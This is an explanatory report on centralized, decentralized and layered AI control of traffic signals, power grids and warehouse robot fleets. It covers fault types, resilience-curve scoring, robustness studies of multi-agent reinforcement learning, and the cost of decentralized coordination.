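# Centralized and decentralized AI control of infrastructure when parts fail or are compromised

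## What centralized and decentralized AI control mean in infrastructure

Power grids, road networks and automated warehouses depend on controllers, which are programs that read measurements and set equipment. A controller might raise a generator's output when demand climbs, or hold a traffic light green while a queue clears. Engineers wrote the rules for most of these programs by hand. Researchers have also built AI controllers that learn their rules from data or from practice in a simulator, and some now run real road junctions. Whoever installs controllers must decide how many to use, what each one measures, and whether they exchange messages. These choices affect how well the system works on an ordinary day, and they strongly influence what happens when a sensor sticks, a communication link fails, a server crashes or an attacker gets in.

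A town with twenty signalized junctions could control its lights in three ways. In a centralized system, one computer in the traffic office receives the queue lengths from every junction and sends back every change of light. In a decentralized system, each junction has its own computer in a roadside cabinet, which reads only the detectors on its own approaches. In a combined system, the cabinets switch the lights, and the office computer adjusts their timings every few minutes so that the greens along the main road line up. If the office computer crashes in the centralized system, all twenty junctions lose their controller at once, and what the lights do next depends on whether the cabinets hold a simple backup plan. If one cabinet crashes in the decentralized system, the other nineteen keep working, though even in normal operation they have no information about a queue two streets away.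 The combined system can keep the lights running without the office computer, but it needs more equipment and has two sets of rules that may conflict.

### Four ways to divide the work

In centralized control, one controller receives all measurements and sends all commands. In decentralized control, each controller acts on its own local measurements, without messages from others. Distributed control adds messages between neighbours, so a junction can get advance notice of thirty approaching cars. In layered control, local controllers act on their own and a coordinator above them adjusts their goals or settings. When several controllers act side by side, researchers call each one an agent.

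*Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (Song, Eder et al., 2026) compares centralized and decentralized control of traffic signals on a simulated road with three junctions. Every 17 seconds, each junction either kept its current green or switched. The centralized controller received traffic data from all three junctions and set all the signals, while the decentralized version used a separate controller for each junction, with data from that junction only. When nothing had failed, the centralized controller gave the shortest travel times, and those under decentralized control were only slightly longer.

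Authors use the labels loosely, and many systems called "decentralized" pass messages between neighbours, which makes them distributed in the sense above. This matters for claims about robustness (how much performance a system keeps while a disturbance lasts), because lost messages can degrade the performance of a distributed controller but not of one that never receives any.

### How a controller learns

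Most learned controllers in this field are trained with reinforcement learning. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2025), in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*, define it as a technique in which an agent learns from experience how to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a reward. For example, a controller at a road junction receives the state of the traffic, such as the number of cars queuing in each lane, and takes an action, either keeping the green or switching. After the traffic moves, the controller receives a reward, a number that scores the result, such as the negative of the queue length. The controller's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy over many attempts to maximize the total reward over time.

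The phrase "over time" carries most of the difficulty, because clearing one junction now may jam the next one a minute later. A standard device for this, which Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022), in *The Real Deal*, explain through traffic signals, is a function that gives the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards from taking the best actions afterward. The controller picks the action with the highest value.

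AI traffic controllers are trained in simulators because untrained ones aren't allowed to practise on real streets. Song and colleagues trained theirs through 500 simulated runs of 10,000 seconds each, about 58 days of traffic in total, all at one level of demand. Real streets differ from simulated ones in ways the training never covered, which researchers call the reality gap.

A single controller for the whole town fits this scheme unchanged, but the number of choices grows exponentially with the number of junctions. Twenty junctions with two options each give 2<sup>20</sup> combinations, just over a million, at every step. A neural network with a separate output for each junction avoids listing the combinations, but it still has to learn how the junctions interact. Rezaali, Yazdani and Abdoos (2025), in *A Semi Centralized Training Decentralized Execution Architecture for Multi-Agent Deep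 Reinforcement Learning*, consider full centralization intractable at city scale and say it brings heavy communication and delay.

Multi-agent reinforcement learning gives each junction its own learner instead. The formal model for this has an unwieldy name, the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or dec-POMDP. In the traffic case it has these parts. There is a true state $s$, the position of every queue in town. Each junction $i$ receives only an observation $o^{(i)}$, what its own detectors measure, and takes an action $a^{(i)}$. All the actions together, along with chance, determine the next state ("Markov" means that the present state and actions are enough to give the odds of what comes next). Rewards follow. The difference between the architectures then comes down to what goes into the policy:

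$$\text{centralized: } \pi(s)=(a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(n)})\qquad\qquad \text{decentralized: } \pi_i(o^{(i)})=a^{(i)}$$

Suppose the road leading into junction 2 is empty near the stop line. There may be no car coming for a kilometre, or junction 1 may have just released a column of thirty. The detectors at junction 2 give the same reading in both cases, so a decentralized policy that uses only their current readings must act the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. Chen and colleagues note that decentralized partially observable Markov decision processes (dec-POMDPs), which describe this kind of problem, are the hardest to solve of the models they review.

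In the strict textbook form, all agents share one reward. Chen and colleagues describe a version in which each junction has its own reward. Song and colleagues used that version for their decentralized controllers, so each learned to shorten the queues at its own junction. Such a reward does not penalize a junction for sending too much traffic into the next street.

### Where a policy learns and where it acts

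An AI control system can be centralized during training and decentralized in operation. Rezaali and colleagues classify traffic research by this distinction. In fully centralized designs, a single network learns and acts for every junction. In fully decentralized designs, each junction learns from its own experience and acts by itself, with no central server at any stage, though some designs let neighbours share what they have learned. The most common arrangement in multi-agent research, centralized training with decentralized execution, falls between these. During training, a central program uses data from all the agents to score each agent's choices. After deployment, each agent acts on local information.

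The two stages have different weak points. If the town uses this middle arrangement and the training server fails a month after installation, the lights keep working and the town loses only the ability to retrain them. But a mistake made or planted during training reaches every cabinet. For one of the controllers in their experiment, Song and colleagues trained a single policy, gave an identical copy to each of the three junctions, and later placed the same copy, without retraining, at all thirteen junctions of a longer road. Control on that road is decentralized, but a flaw in the policy would be present at every junction.

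Rezaali and colleagues propose a regional compromise between centralized and decentralized control. They group closely linked junctions, train centrally within each group, and let each junction choose its own action. But each junction's policy uses both local and regional information, so the "decentralized execution" in the paper's title requires working data links within the region.

### The layers that already exist

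Learned controllers join existing control systems. Power grids, signals and warehouses divide control into layers, mostly with conventional programs, according to how fast something has to happen and how much information it takes.

The power grid is the clearest case. Alternating-current grids in North America run at 60 hertz, and the frequency drops when supply falls short of demand. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which is responsible for the reliability of the continent's grid, describes what happens when a large generator fails. In the first seconds, the spinning mass of the remaining generators gives up energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Also within seconds, governors on those generators detect the lower frequency and raise output without any outside signal, much as cruise control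 does in a car. They stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz.

That is the job of the next layer, which works over one to ten minutes. A computer for each control area gathers readings every two to six seconds, calculates how far the area is out of balance, and signals generators to raise or lower output. In a worked example from NERC, an area has agreed to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310 while the frequency is 60.01 hertz. Of the extra 10 megawatts, 5 are the area's required contribution to lowering the slightly high frequency, so it should generate 5 more. No single generator could do this calculation, because it requires readings from every line that crosses the area's border. Dispatchers can intervene manually at this stage, and over the following ten minutes to several hours people and programs arrange reserves for the next failure. NERC's older *Frequency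 Response Standard Background Document* (2012) also distinguishes a first response, from devices acting on local conditions, from a second, from a centralized control system. Separately, human operators watch the transmission lines from control centres and intervene when one nears overheating.

Traffic signals are organized in a similar way. Chen and colleagues describe three levels: a traffic management centre, field masters that each coordinate a small group of junctions, and the local controller in each junction's cabinet. By their figures, 90 percent of signal systems in the United States followed this pattern. *Publication 149, Chapter 11*, a manual from Pennsylvania's transport department (PennDOT), describes an arrangement in which the masters send commands to the junctions every second and contact the central computer only when something fails or in response to its requests.

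In a warehouse, a fleet manager coordinates the robots. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper by Amazon researchers, describes a centralized coordinator that assigns robots tasks, such as carrying a shelf of goods to a workstation. A fleet manager exists largely to prevent the congestion and deadlock that arise when hundreds of robots move around the same floor at once.

### Where AI controllers run in 2026

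In 2022, Chen and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed a traffic signal controller based on reinforcement learning. AI has since been used to control traffic signals, mostly through other methods. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Real-Time AI-Assisted Traffic Signal Control System in San Anselmo, California* (2026) covers a controller that has run the busiest junction in Marin County since August 2025. It tracks cars, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, simulates the next moments up to ten times a second, and picks the best of a set of permitted signal plans. Time spent at the junction fell by about 30 percent. This is local control at one site, limited to the permitted plans.

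Beijing has done this on a larger scale. According to Beijing Daily's *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (2026), a platform in Haidian district runs 19 junctions and can work out about 200 signal plans from live traffic within 50 seconds. Average speed rose by about 21 percent at 13 of the junctions. Beijing Daily's *“AI交警”上岗北京朝阳62个路口，朝阳路等灯次数少了一半* (2026) describes a system of five agents that has run at 62 junctions in Chaoyang district since June. The agents respectively coordinate the system, diagnose jams, optimize signal timings, send them out and evaluate the result. Delays at the main junctions have fallen by more than 15 percent on average. Because the five agents divide the work by function and serve all the junctions together, the system is much closer to centralized control than to a town where every signal cabinet acts alone.

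Reinforcement learning for traffic signal control is still mostly tested in simulation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Simulation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Traffic Signal Control in Toronto, Canada* (2026) reports a typical result, up to 19 percent less total time on the road than under the city's own plan on a simulated Sheppard Avenue. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) objects that such comparisons often use fixed timings as the baseline, when adaptive systems are the real state of practice. Another 2026 study trained signals to help a road network recover from disruption. According to its announcement on AlphaGalileo, *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, the controller would still need local calibration, compliance with signal-safety rules, and tests under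 real disturbances with people supervising before field use.

Grid operators are even more cautious. Since 2019 the French transmission operator RTE has run competitions in which learned agents reroute power by switching lines and reconnecting substations, in a simulator that moves in five-minute steps. Van der Sar and colleagues present these agents as aids to human operators. Most of this work uses one agent for the grid, but a 2025 design by Mol and colleagues, which appears in *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), splits the possible actions among several agents under a central coordinator. The US Department of Energy is funding AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026).

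The largest learned system is in warehouses. When Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025, it also said that DeepFleet would coordinate robot movements across its network and cut their travel time by 10 percent. AWS, the company's cloud business, now describes DeepFleet as coordinating thousands of drive units. The DeepFleet research paper describes only models that predict where robots will go, as groundwork for later tools that route them.

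### Two opposing claims

Ding and Pournaras (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures*, argue that the AI agents controlling infrastructure should be trained and operated without a central controller. Infrastructure is large, so gathering all its data in one place takes time and bandwidth. Its owners often cannot pool their data, since a substation or a small local grid may hold records that it should not share. The whole system may also collapse if a central controller fails or is compromised. Ding and Pournaras argue that agents trained on partial information keep working when one junction or link is lost, because they never depended on information about the whole system. Each agent's actions also change the conditions its neighbours face, so the agents learn to adapt to one another, which they expect to help a network reorganize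 after a disruption.

They offer no experiments, and their argument about failure shows only that losing a sole controller is worse than losing one of twenty. It does not compare a decentralized town with a centralized one whose cabinets hold a backup plan, and a buyer would hardly choose a centralized system without that backup.

Ding and Pournaras acknowledge two unsolved problems. The first is credit assignment, or working out whose action caused a result. On a jammed road, a junction's controller cannot easily determine whether its queue comes from its own timing, too much traffic released upstream, or a blocked exit downstream, so it may learn the wrong lesson and overreact. The second is communication. Without a central trainer, the agents must exchange what they have learned over links that have limited capacity and sometimes fail, and stale information can let a local disruption spread.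 This is in some tension with the argument for robustness, because the agents are supposed to cope well when messages fail but need messages to learn to cooperate. Much of what Ding and Pournaras call decentralized is distributed in the terms used here.

The opposing claim is that only a centre has enough information to coordinate the parts, detect faults and answer to a supervisor. On coordination, the travel times that Song and colleagues measured slightly support this claim, but *DeepFleet* offers some evidence against it. Its best model for predicting a robot's path used only the robot's surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots, and after 60 seconds its predicted paths were off by about 9 metres on average. Two models that received the whole floor were off by 16 and 25 metres, although both were at least nearly nine times larger. The models also differed in design and training data,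 and predicting movement is not the same as controlling it, so this is only a hint that local information is very useful for coordination.

Centralized control can make faults easier to detect. To the controller at a road junction, a vehicle detector stuck at zero looks the same as an empty road. A central controller that also receives the count from the junction upstream can notice that twenty cars went in and none came out. A message from the neighbouring junction would also work, which weakens the case for full centralization. Centralized control can also simplify supervision, because people already watch grids and signals from central rooms, and a single controller gives them one record to read and one place to intervene.

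All of this depends on the centre receiving true information on time. Chen and colleagues found that transport agencies often lost data or received it late because of poor signal strength.

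## Listing the faults and scoring how service degrades

To compare two designs, a tester needs a list of faults to inflict on both, covering more than lost and late data, and a way to score the service that remains. Both should be chosen before the first test, because a seller who picks the fault or the score afterwards can make almost any design look good.

### Five kinds of fault

The same fault can look quite different in a grid, a signal network and a fleet of robots or vans.

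| Fault | Power grid | Traffic signals | Warehouse or delivery fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing measurements | A voltage sensor sticks at its last value | A detector reads zero while cars queue over it | A robot misjudges its position by a metre |
| Lost or late messages | An order to raise output reaches a generator a minute late | A junction gets no notice of the cars its neighbour has released | A van never receives its new route |
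| Controller out of service | The control-area computer crashes and generators receive no orders | A cabinet's computer fails and its lights go dark | The fleet manager crashes and the robots stop where they are |
| Compromised controller | An attacker opens circuit breakers from the operators' own screens | An attacker holds a main road on red | An attacker sends fifty robots into one aisle |
| Common-cause failure | A bad update stops every battery controller of one make | One stolen password opens every cabinet | One error in a shared map misroutes every robot |

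A missing measurement is usually easier to handle than a wrong one. Engineers can program a controller to detect that readings have stopped and use the last good value or a typical value for that hour. A wrong but plausible reading doesn't trigger this fallback. A test therefore needs to include both missing and false readings, and the false ones should stay within the normal range, since even a crude filter would reject a negative number of queued cars.

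Late messages can do more harm than lost ones. At 50 kilometres per hour, a column of cars reaches a junction 500 metres away in 36 seconds. If the message announcing the column takes a minute to arrive, the junction prepares for cars that reached it 24 seconds earlier.

When a controller stops, the equipment it runs may hold its last command, shut down, or switch to a fallback controller, which is a simple, tested rule that takes over when the main controller or its data fail. The outcome depends on which of these happens, so studies of controller failure are hard to compare unless they state which one they simulated. Losing one controller is a much bigger fault in a town with centralized control than in one with decentralized control, so a fair test should start from a physical cause, such as a power cut at one site, and disable whatever that cause would take out in each design.

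A controller is compromised when an attacker directs it or feeds it false data. Attackers choose the moment and the command that do the most damage, so random errors are a poor model of an attack. *Multidimensional Resilience for Electrical Power Systems* (Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos, 2026) describes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid. Intruders got into the system that operators use to monitor and switch the network, disconnected substations remotely, and blacked out several regions without having to damage any equipment.

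In a common-cause failure, one cause disables many components at once, so adding more controllers of the same kind gives little protection.

Frost (2026), in *Communication Robustness in Cyber-Physical Energy Systems based on Controlled Self-Organization*, uses a similar list of faults to test software agents that coordinate small energy sources by exchanging messages. The faults are failed units, failed communication, delays and falsified data.

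### The service curve

Engineers usually score a fault with a service curve, often called a resilience curve, which graphs how much service a system delivers before, during and after the fault. Poulin and Kane (2021) reviewed 273 publications in *Infrastructure Resilience Curves* and traced the curve to a 2003 paper by Bruneau and colleagues. In that first version, service dropped at once and then climbed back in a roughly straight line, so the loss formed a triangle. Later versions allow for failures that spread, a flat stretch before repairs begin, and systems that never return to their old level.

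The tester has to decide what "service" means. Poulin and Kane sort the options into availability (how much of the system works), productivity (how much service it delivers) and quality (how good that service is). For a signal network, these might be the share of junctions with working lights, the number of cars that get through per hour, and the average delay. Availability was the most common choice in the publications they reviewed and is often the easiest to model. It is a bad choice for testing controllers, because a controller that acts on false data can jam the streets while all the lights still work.

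Frost scores the agents' joint plans on quality, feasibility and how much of the system they cover. The separate feasibility score is useful because a plan can look excellent but require more power than a battery can supply.

A curve also needs a reference level, which should be the same for every design being compared. Suppose a centralized design normally serves 100 cars a minute and drops to 90 during a fault, while a decentralized one drops from 95 to 90. If each is measured against its own normal level, the decentralized design loses half as much, yet drivers get the same service from both. The scoring also needs to account for changes in demand. Poulin and Kane describe a study in which evacuations reduced the demand for water, so the water system's score went up in the short term. Similarly, average delay may fall during a traffic failure because drivers have given up and gone home.

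Testers usually reduce the curve to a few numbers. The lowest level is the worst point that service reaches. The time to recover runs from the first drop to the return to normal or, where a system never fully returns, to some agreed mark such as 95 percent. The area lost combines depth and duration:

$$L=\int_{t_0}^{t_c}\big(R(t)-P(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here $P(t)$ is the service delivered at time $t$, $R(t)$ is the reference level, and $t_0$ and $t_c$ are the start and end of the test. If a grid falls 200 megawatts short for three hours, the area lost is 600 megawatt-hours.

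Two designs can rank differently on these measures. Suppose that design A falls from 100 to 60, stays there for 10 minutes, and then recovers evenly over the next 20. It loses 40 × 10 = 400 unit-minutes before recovery begins and half of 40 × 20, another 400, during recovery, for a total of 800. Design B falls only to 85 but stays there for 60 minutes, so it loses 15 × 60 = 900. A loses less service in total and recovers sooner, but B's lowest level is higher. If the city requires service to stay at 80 or above, A breaks the rule for 20 minutes and B never does.

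Test length can also reverse the ranking. After 30 minutes, A has lost its full 800, while B has lost only 450. B looks better on area lost in any test shorter than about 53 minutes.

Only one publication in Poulin and Kane's review compared ways of summarizing a curve. It studied a traffic system, and scoring by a threshold led to a different recommendation from scoring by area. There is no general rule for choosing a measure, so the tester must choose one in advance, according to what the operator fears. An operator worried that a deep drop will set off further failures should look at the lowest level, while a city counting hours lost in traffic should look at the area.

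None of these numbers measures how the loss is spread among users. A service score of 85 might mean that every driver travels a little more slowly, or that 15 percent of drivers can't leave their street. The results need a separate column for the share of users cut off entirely.

Averaging over repeated runs also causes problems, and Poulin and Kane warn against condensing many curves into one "expected" curve. If service falls to zero for a different six minutes in each of ten simulated one-hour runs, the averaged curve is a flat line at 90% of full service, even though every run included a total blackout. It is safer to score each run first and then report the spread of scores, including the worst.

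### Stretching beyond the design

Most control engineers use "resilience" to mean how well a system recovers after a disturbance. Researchers in resilience engineering think this is too narrow. David Woods, one of the field's founders, lists four meanings in use in *Four concepts for resilience* (2015): rebound from trauma, a synonym for robustness, the opposite of brittleness, and network architecture that can keep adapting to future surprises. A service curve represents rebound and robustness reasonably well but does much worse with the other two.

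*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2016) defines brittleness as a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. The opposite is "graceful extensibility", the ability to stretch when a surprise reaches those limits by bringing in new resources or changing priorities, as an emergency room does after a mass accident. Every system has such limits because resources are finite and conditions change, and Woods argues that the people responsible generally overestimate how far away the limits are.

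Graceful extensibility differs from graceful degradation, in which service falls in proportion to the fault instead of collapsing. A signal network degrades gracefully if losing two detectors reduces service about twice as much as losing one. It has graceful extensibility if officers can get to the junctions and direct traffic by hand when the whole signal plan fails.

Woods proposes measuring how close a system is to saturation, the point at which current demands have used up its room to respond. Two power grids may both be meeting all demand, with service curves at 100, while one has 1,000 megawatts in reserve and the other has 50. If a 500-megawatt generator then fails, only the second grid's curve will drop. A traffic signal controller that has already extended its green to the longest permitted time also has little or no room left to respond, as does a warehouse with no free floor for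 rerouting robots. A tester can easily log this margin in a simulation and plot it under the service curve.

Woods describes three ways in which the capacity to stretch breaks down, and each has a plausible counterpart among automatic controllers. Responses may come too slowly to keep up with events, as when twenty junctions send alarms to one central computer faster than it can act on them. Groups may work at cross-purposes, each meeting its own goal while making the others' job harder, as when a junction empties its queue into a jammed street. People may also stick with an approach that no longer fits, as will a policy trained before the town changed its road layout.

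The parallels are only suggestive, because Woods's evidence comes from studies of people in hospitals, space shuttle mission control, military units, and the teams that keep large websites running. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods (2018) calls the ability to catch such breakdowns fundamentally human and argues that organizations should push initiative down to the people who act. He also draws on work by Carlson and Doyle to claim that optimizing a system for expected conditions improves its average performance but makes it more fragile to unexpected conditions and increases the proportion of failures that are very large. If this also holds for learned controllers, good performance under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of how they will perform under unexpected ones.

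Eisenberg, Alderson and Seager (2019), in *What's wrong with the critical functionality curve for resilience?*, reject the service curve altogether. They drew several versions of it for the 2017 near-collapse of the Oroville dam, and the scores depended on the timescale and on whether they counted water stored or water released. They thought it was worse that the curves hid the improvised actions that saved the dam.

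The curve does seem to leave out the most important part of how people handled a crisis. The objection is weaker when a tester runs two controllers through the same simulated fault, because nobody in the simulation improvises. But that is also a weakness of the simulation, since a design gets no credit for being easy for human operators to take over.

One partial remedy is to keep increasing the fault until the system breaks. Suppose a tester disables one, two, four and then eight of a town's detectors. If the lowest service levels are 98, 96, 92 and 84, the system degrades gracefully over that range. If a second system's levels are 98, 97, 95 and 40, it is brittle, but a test that stopped at four detectors would have ranked it above the first. Showing these results takes a second graph, with the size of the fault on the horizontal axis, because a service curve shows only one fault at a time.

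### Whether robustness carries over between faults

Testing every fault at every size is expensive, so a buyer might hope that a controller that copes with one fault will cope with the rest. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, training groups of agents on 18 simulated tasks in four environments: robot hands, swarms of small drones, traffic, and voltage control. In the voltage tasks, 6, 22 or 38 agents each adjust one solar inverter, the device that feeds a panel's power into the grid, to keep the voltage within limits across a local network.

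The agents then faced 13 disturbances. Six corrupted what the agents observed, using random noise, errors calculated to mislead the agent most at that moment, or errors chosen by a second learned program to do lasting damage. Each type came in two versions, one with small errors for all agents and one with larger errors for a single agent. Six more corrupted the agents' actions in the same six ways. The last changed the surroundings, for example by scaling solar output up or down by as much as 30 percent, and the worst of 50 samples counted as its result.

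Li and colleagues scored robustness and resilience separately:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal U}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_0\sim\rho_0}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0\Big]\Big]$$

$$J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{u\sim\mathcal U}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim\rho_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0=s_u\Big]\Big]$$

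Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\pi$ is the policy, $u$ is a disturbance drawn from the set $\mathcal U$, and $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, discounted by $\gamma$. For robustness, the run starts from an ordinary state $s_0$, drawn from the usual starting states $\rho_0$, and the disturbance stays on throughout. For resilience, the run starts at time $t_u$ from a state $s_u$ left by the disturbance (one of the states $\rho_u$), and the disturbance is off. On a service curve, the two formulas correspond roughly to the areas under the line during and after the fault. Neither measures the lowest service level or the recovery time, so they cannot distinguish designs A and B above on those points.

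Two drone cases show why the scores can differ. With noisy readings, one pair of drones reached roughly the right places but kept drifting off them, though they flew accurately once the noise stopped. Another pair handled extra obstacles with only minor collisions, but when they started from the state this disturbance had left them in, close to the target, they accelerated too hard and overshot. Li and colleagues attribute such failures to situations that look alike to the agent but need different responses. Similarly, a junction controller that detects an empty road may be unable to distinguish whether thirty cars are approaching or none.

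The full experiment covered 27 conditions (one undisturbed, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience), 18 tasks, 34 training configurations and 5 random seeds, for a total of 82,620 runs. Policies that did well undisturbed also tended to do well under mild disturbances, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances became more severe. That result is compatible with Woods's warning about optimized systems but does not confirm it, since a weaker link is not a trade-off.

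Robustness to one kind of fault did not reliably carry over to another. Scores for corrupted observations, corrupted actions and changed surroundings correlated much less with one another than scores within each group did. Robustness to small errors in all agents was also a poor guide to robustness against a large error in one. Li and colleagues call these kinds of robustness uncorrelated, which slightly overstates their result, because their test shows that the correlations are lower, not that they are zero. The results still support testing each kind of fault separately, both on one controller and on all of them.

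The three learning algorithms were about equally robust overall. MADDPG held up better against corrupted actions, probably because it adds random noise to its actions throughout training, while MAPPO and HAPPO held up better against corrupted observations.

The training settings often mattered more than the algorithm, with the larger effect in 9 of the 18 tasks. Three choices generally helped:

- saving the version of the policy that scored best during training, and not simply the last one;
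- letting the critic, the program that scores the agents' choices during training, learn faster than the agents;
- using Leaky ReLU, a type of artificial neuron that always passes on some signal.

More random exploration in training also helped MAPPO and HAPPO. Giving every agent the same policy made results worse on average, as did two standard techniques: GAE, which estimates how much better an action was than expected, and PopArt, which rescales the values the critic learns.

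Using the best settings for each task raised average performance by 53 percent without disturbances, 35 percent for robustness and 60 percent for resilience. The same settings improved ERNIE, a training method built for robustness, by 89, 66 and 83 percent respectively. These gains are probably overstated, because Li and colleagues chose the settings using the same scores they reported. Their finding about carry-over also suggests that the gains would be smaller against a fault they had not included.

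The paper discusses traffic and voltage separately only for tuning. Identical policies worked well in the traffic tasks, where the agents have similar jobs, and badly in voltage control, where the inverters need different strategies. A lower discount factor, which puts more weight on immediate rewards, worked better in voltage runs of about 200 steps, while a higher one worked better in traffic runs of about 1,000 steps. The carry-over result pools all 18 tasks, 12 of which involve robot hands or drones, so it may not hold equally for infrastructure.

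Only one of the three traffic tasks controls signals, on a simulated grid of 25 junctions. The other two control lines of vehicles following a leader. Li and colleagues left out a model of 28 junctions in Monaco because its junctions differ in what they can observe and do, though junctions in real towns differ in these ways too. They did not directly test lost messages, late messages or a dead controller. Random actions are at best a rough substitute, since a failed signal cabinet goes dark or runs a backup plan rather than picking greens at random. All the policies were learned and acted decentrally, with some messages between neighbours in the traffic tasks, so the study does not compare them with centralized control.

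It also applied one disturbance at a time. Ortega Romero and Zografopoulos simulated combinations of disturbances on a standard model grid with 39 connection points, using three increasingly severe attacks inspired by the December 2025 attack on Polish energy infrastructure. On their own index, cascading and simultaneous failures degraded the grid nearly eight times as much as isolated stress did. The index assumes that failures amplify each other, so the multiple depends partly on their modelling choices. The scenarios also vary the attack but not the control architecture. Even a much smaller multiple would justify testing a few pairs of faults, starting with those that tend to occur together, such as a storm that cuts both the power and the data link to the same cabinet.

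## What decentralization costs when everything works

Two designs seldom give the same service on an ordinary day, and a tester needs to know the gap before breaking anything. A single controller that receives every measurement can in principle do at least as well as any group of local controllers, because its policy could simply reproduce their actions. Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, call the local controllers' shortfall the price of decentralization and define it as

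$$\Delta_{\text{dec}}=\frac{C_{\text{dec}}-C^*}{C^*}\times 100\%$$

Here $C_{\text{dec}}$ is the expected cost under decentralized control and $C^*$ is the cost under the best centralized policy. If a town's drivers lose 105 hours a day under local control and would lose 100 under the best central control, the price is 5 percent.

By this definition, the price is never negative. But nobody knows the optimum for large systems, so most studies compare local controllers with a central controller the researchers were able to train. In these comparisons, either kind of controller can perform better.

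### Seeing less and guessing more

Local controllers perform worse partly because they have less information, like the junction whose detectors can't distinguish an empty road from one with thirty cars on the way. In simulations of a power network with 34 connection points, Hossain, Gautam and colleagues (2024) found that agents controlling voltage did better when they also received data on solar output and demand.

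Decentralized controllers also have to guess what the others will do, and extra sensors don't solve that. Suppose a tunnel has two pumps, either of which could keep it dry alone. Both have broken down, and each has its own maintenance agent. A repair costs 1. If neither agent repairs its pump, the tunnel floods, at a cost of 5.

| | Agent 2 repairs | Agent 2 does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 repairs | 2 | 1 |
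| Agent 1 does nothing | 1 | 5 |

A central planner would order one repair and pay 1. Now suppose the two agents run identical copies of one policy, see the same readings and can't communicate. Any fixed rule makes them act alike, so they pay either 2 or 5. They can do a little better by choosing at random. If each repairs with probability $p$, the expected cost is

$$C(p)=2p+5(1-p)^2$$

If each agent repairs with probability $p$, the expected cost is $2p+5(1-p)^2$. The first term is the average repair bill, and the second is the cost of a flood times the chance that neither agent repairs. The slope, $2-10(1-p)$, is zero at $p=0.8$, where the cost is 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8. A central controller would send one agent at a cost of 1, so the price of decentralization is 80 percent, even though both agents know everything about the pumps.

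With fixed roles, where agent 1 always repairs and agent 2 never does, the cost is 1 again, but the tunnel floods if agent 1 fails. The randomizing pair does better in that case, because the surviving agent still repairs with probability 0.8 and the expected cost stays at 0.8 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. Fixed roles still have the lower expected cost unless agent 1 is out of action more than 20 percent of the time.

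The spare pump protects against hardware failure, but it also causes the coordination problem. If the tunnel needed both pumps, the ideal would be for both agents to make repairs, and identical agents can do that without communicating. When one pump is enough, each agent's right action depends on what the other does, and they have to settle which one makes the repair.

Some training methods can't learn to split the work. Bhustali and colleagues analyse a general form of this game under value decomposition, a family of methods in which each agent learns its own score for each action. The simplest version adds the agents' scores together to estimate the joint reward. With the costs above, each agent's best-fitting score for repairing is 1.5 points higher than its score for doing nothing, whether the tunnel needs one pump or both. Both agents therefore always repair, at a total cost of 2 even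 when 1 would be enough. A more flexible version that combines the scores through any increasing function also fails, because it must rank an agent's actions in the same order whatever the other agent does.

Agents that learn side by side face another problem, illustrated by the Climb Game. Two agents each have three actions. They earn 11 if both pick the first, but lose 30 if one picks the first and the other the second. Against a partner that is still choosing at random, the first action loses about 6 on average, so learners tend to abandon it before the partner has settled down. In tests by Bhustali and colleagues, several of the multi-agent methods usually settled on a safer pair of actions worth 7, while the two learned central controllers reliably found the pair worth 11.

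### When the central policy is too big to find

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of components, which favors decentralization. A central controller of a hundred components with three possible actions each would have about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> joint actions to choose from, while each of a hundred separate agents would have three.

Power grids reach such numbers quickly. A typical model substation has two internal connection points, called buses, and each line, generator and load can attach to either one. Operators can relieve an overloaded line by regrouping these attachments, which changes the grid's topology and reroutes the power. Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues (2026), in *MARL2GRID-TR*, give the number of possible regroupings at one substation as

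$$N=2^{\,N_{\text{lines}}+N_{\text{gens}}+N_{\text{loads}}-1}-1$$

A substation with seven attachments has 63 switching options, and one with seventeen has 65,535. The input also grows with the size of the grid. In one model with 118 substations, a central controller reads 4,460 numbers at each step, while a regional agent for the same switching task reads between 61 and 431. Dividing the grid still leaves one regional agent with more than 65,000 actions to choose from.

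Many designs limit the options at each step by changing only one substation at a time. De Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025), in *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, count 178 such changes on a 14-substation grid. Successive changes can still lead to about 390 billion arrangements, and a good policy has to plan several steps ahead.

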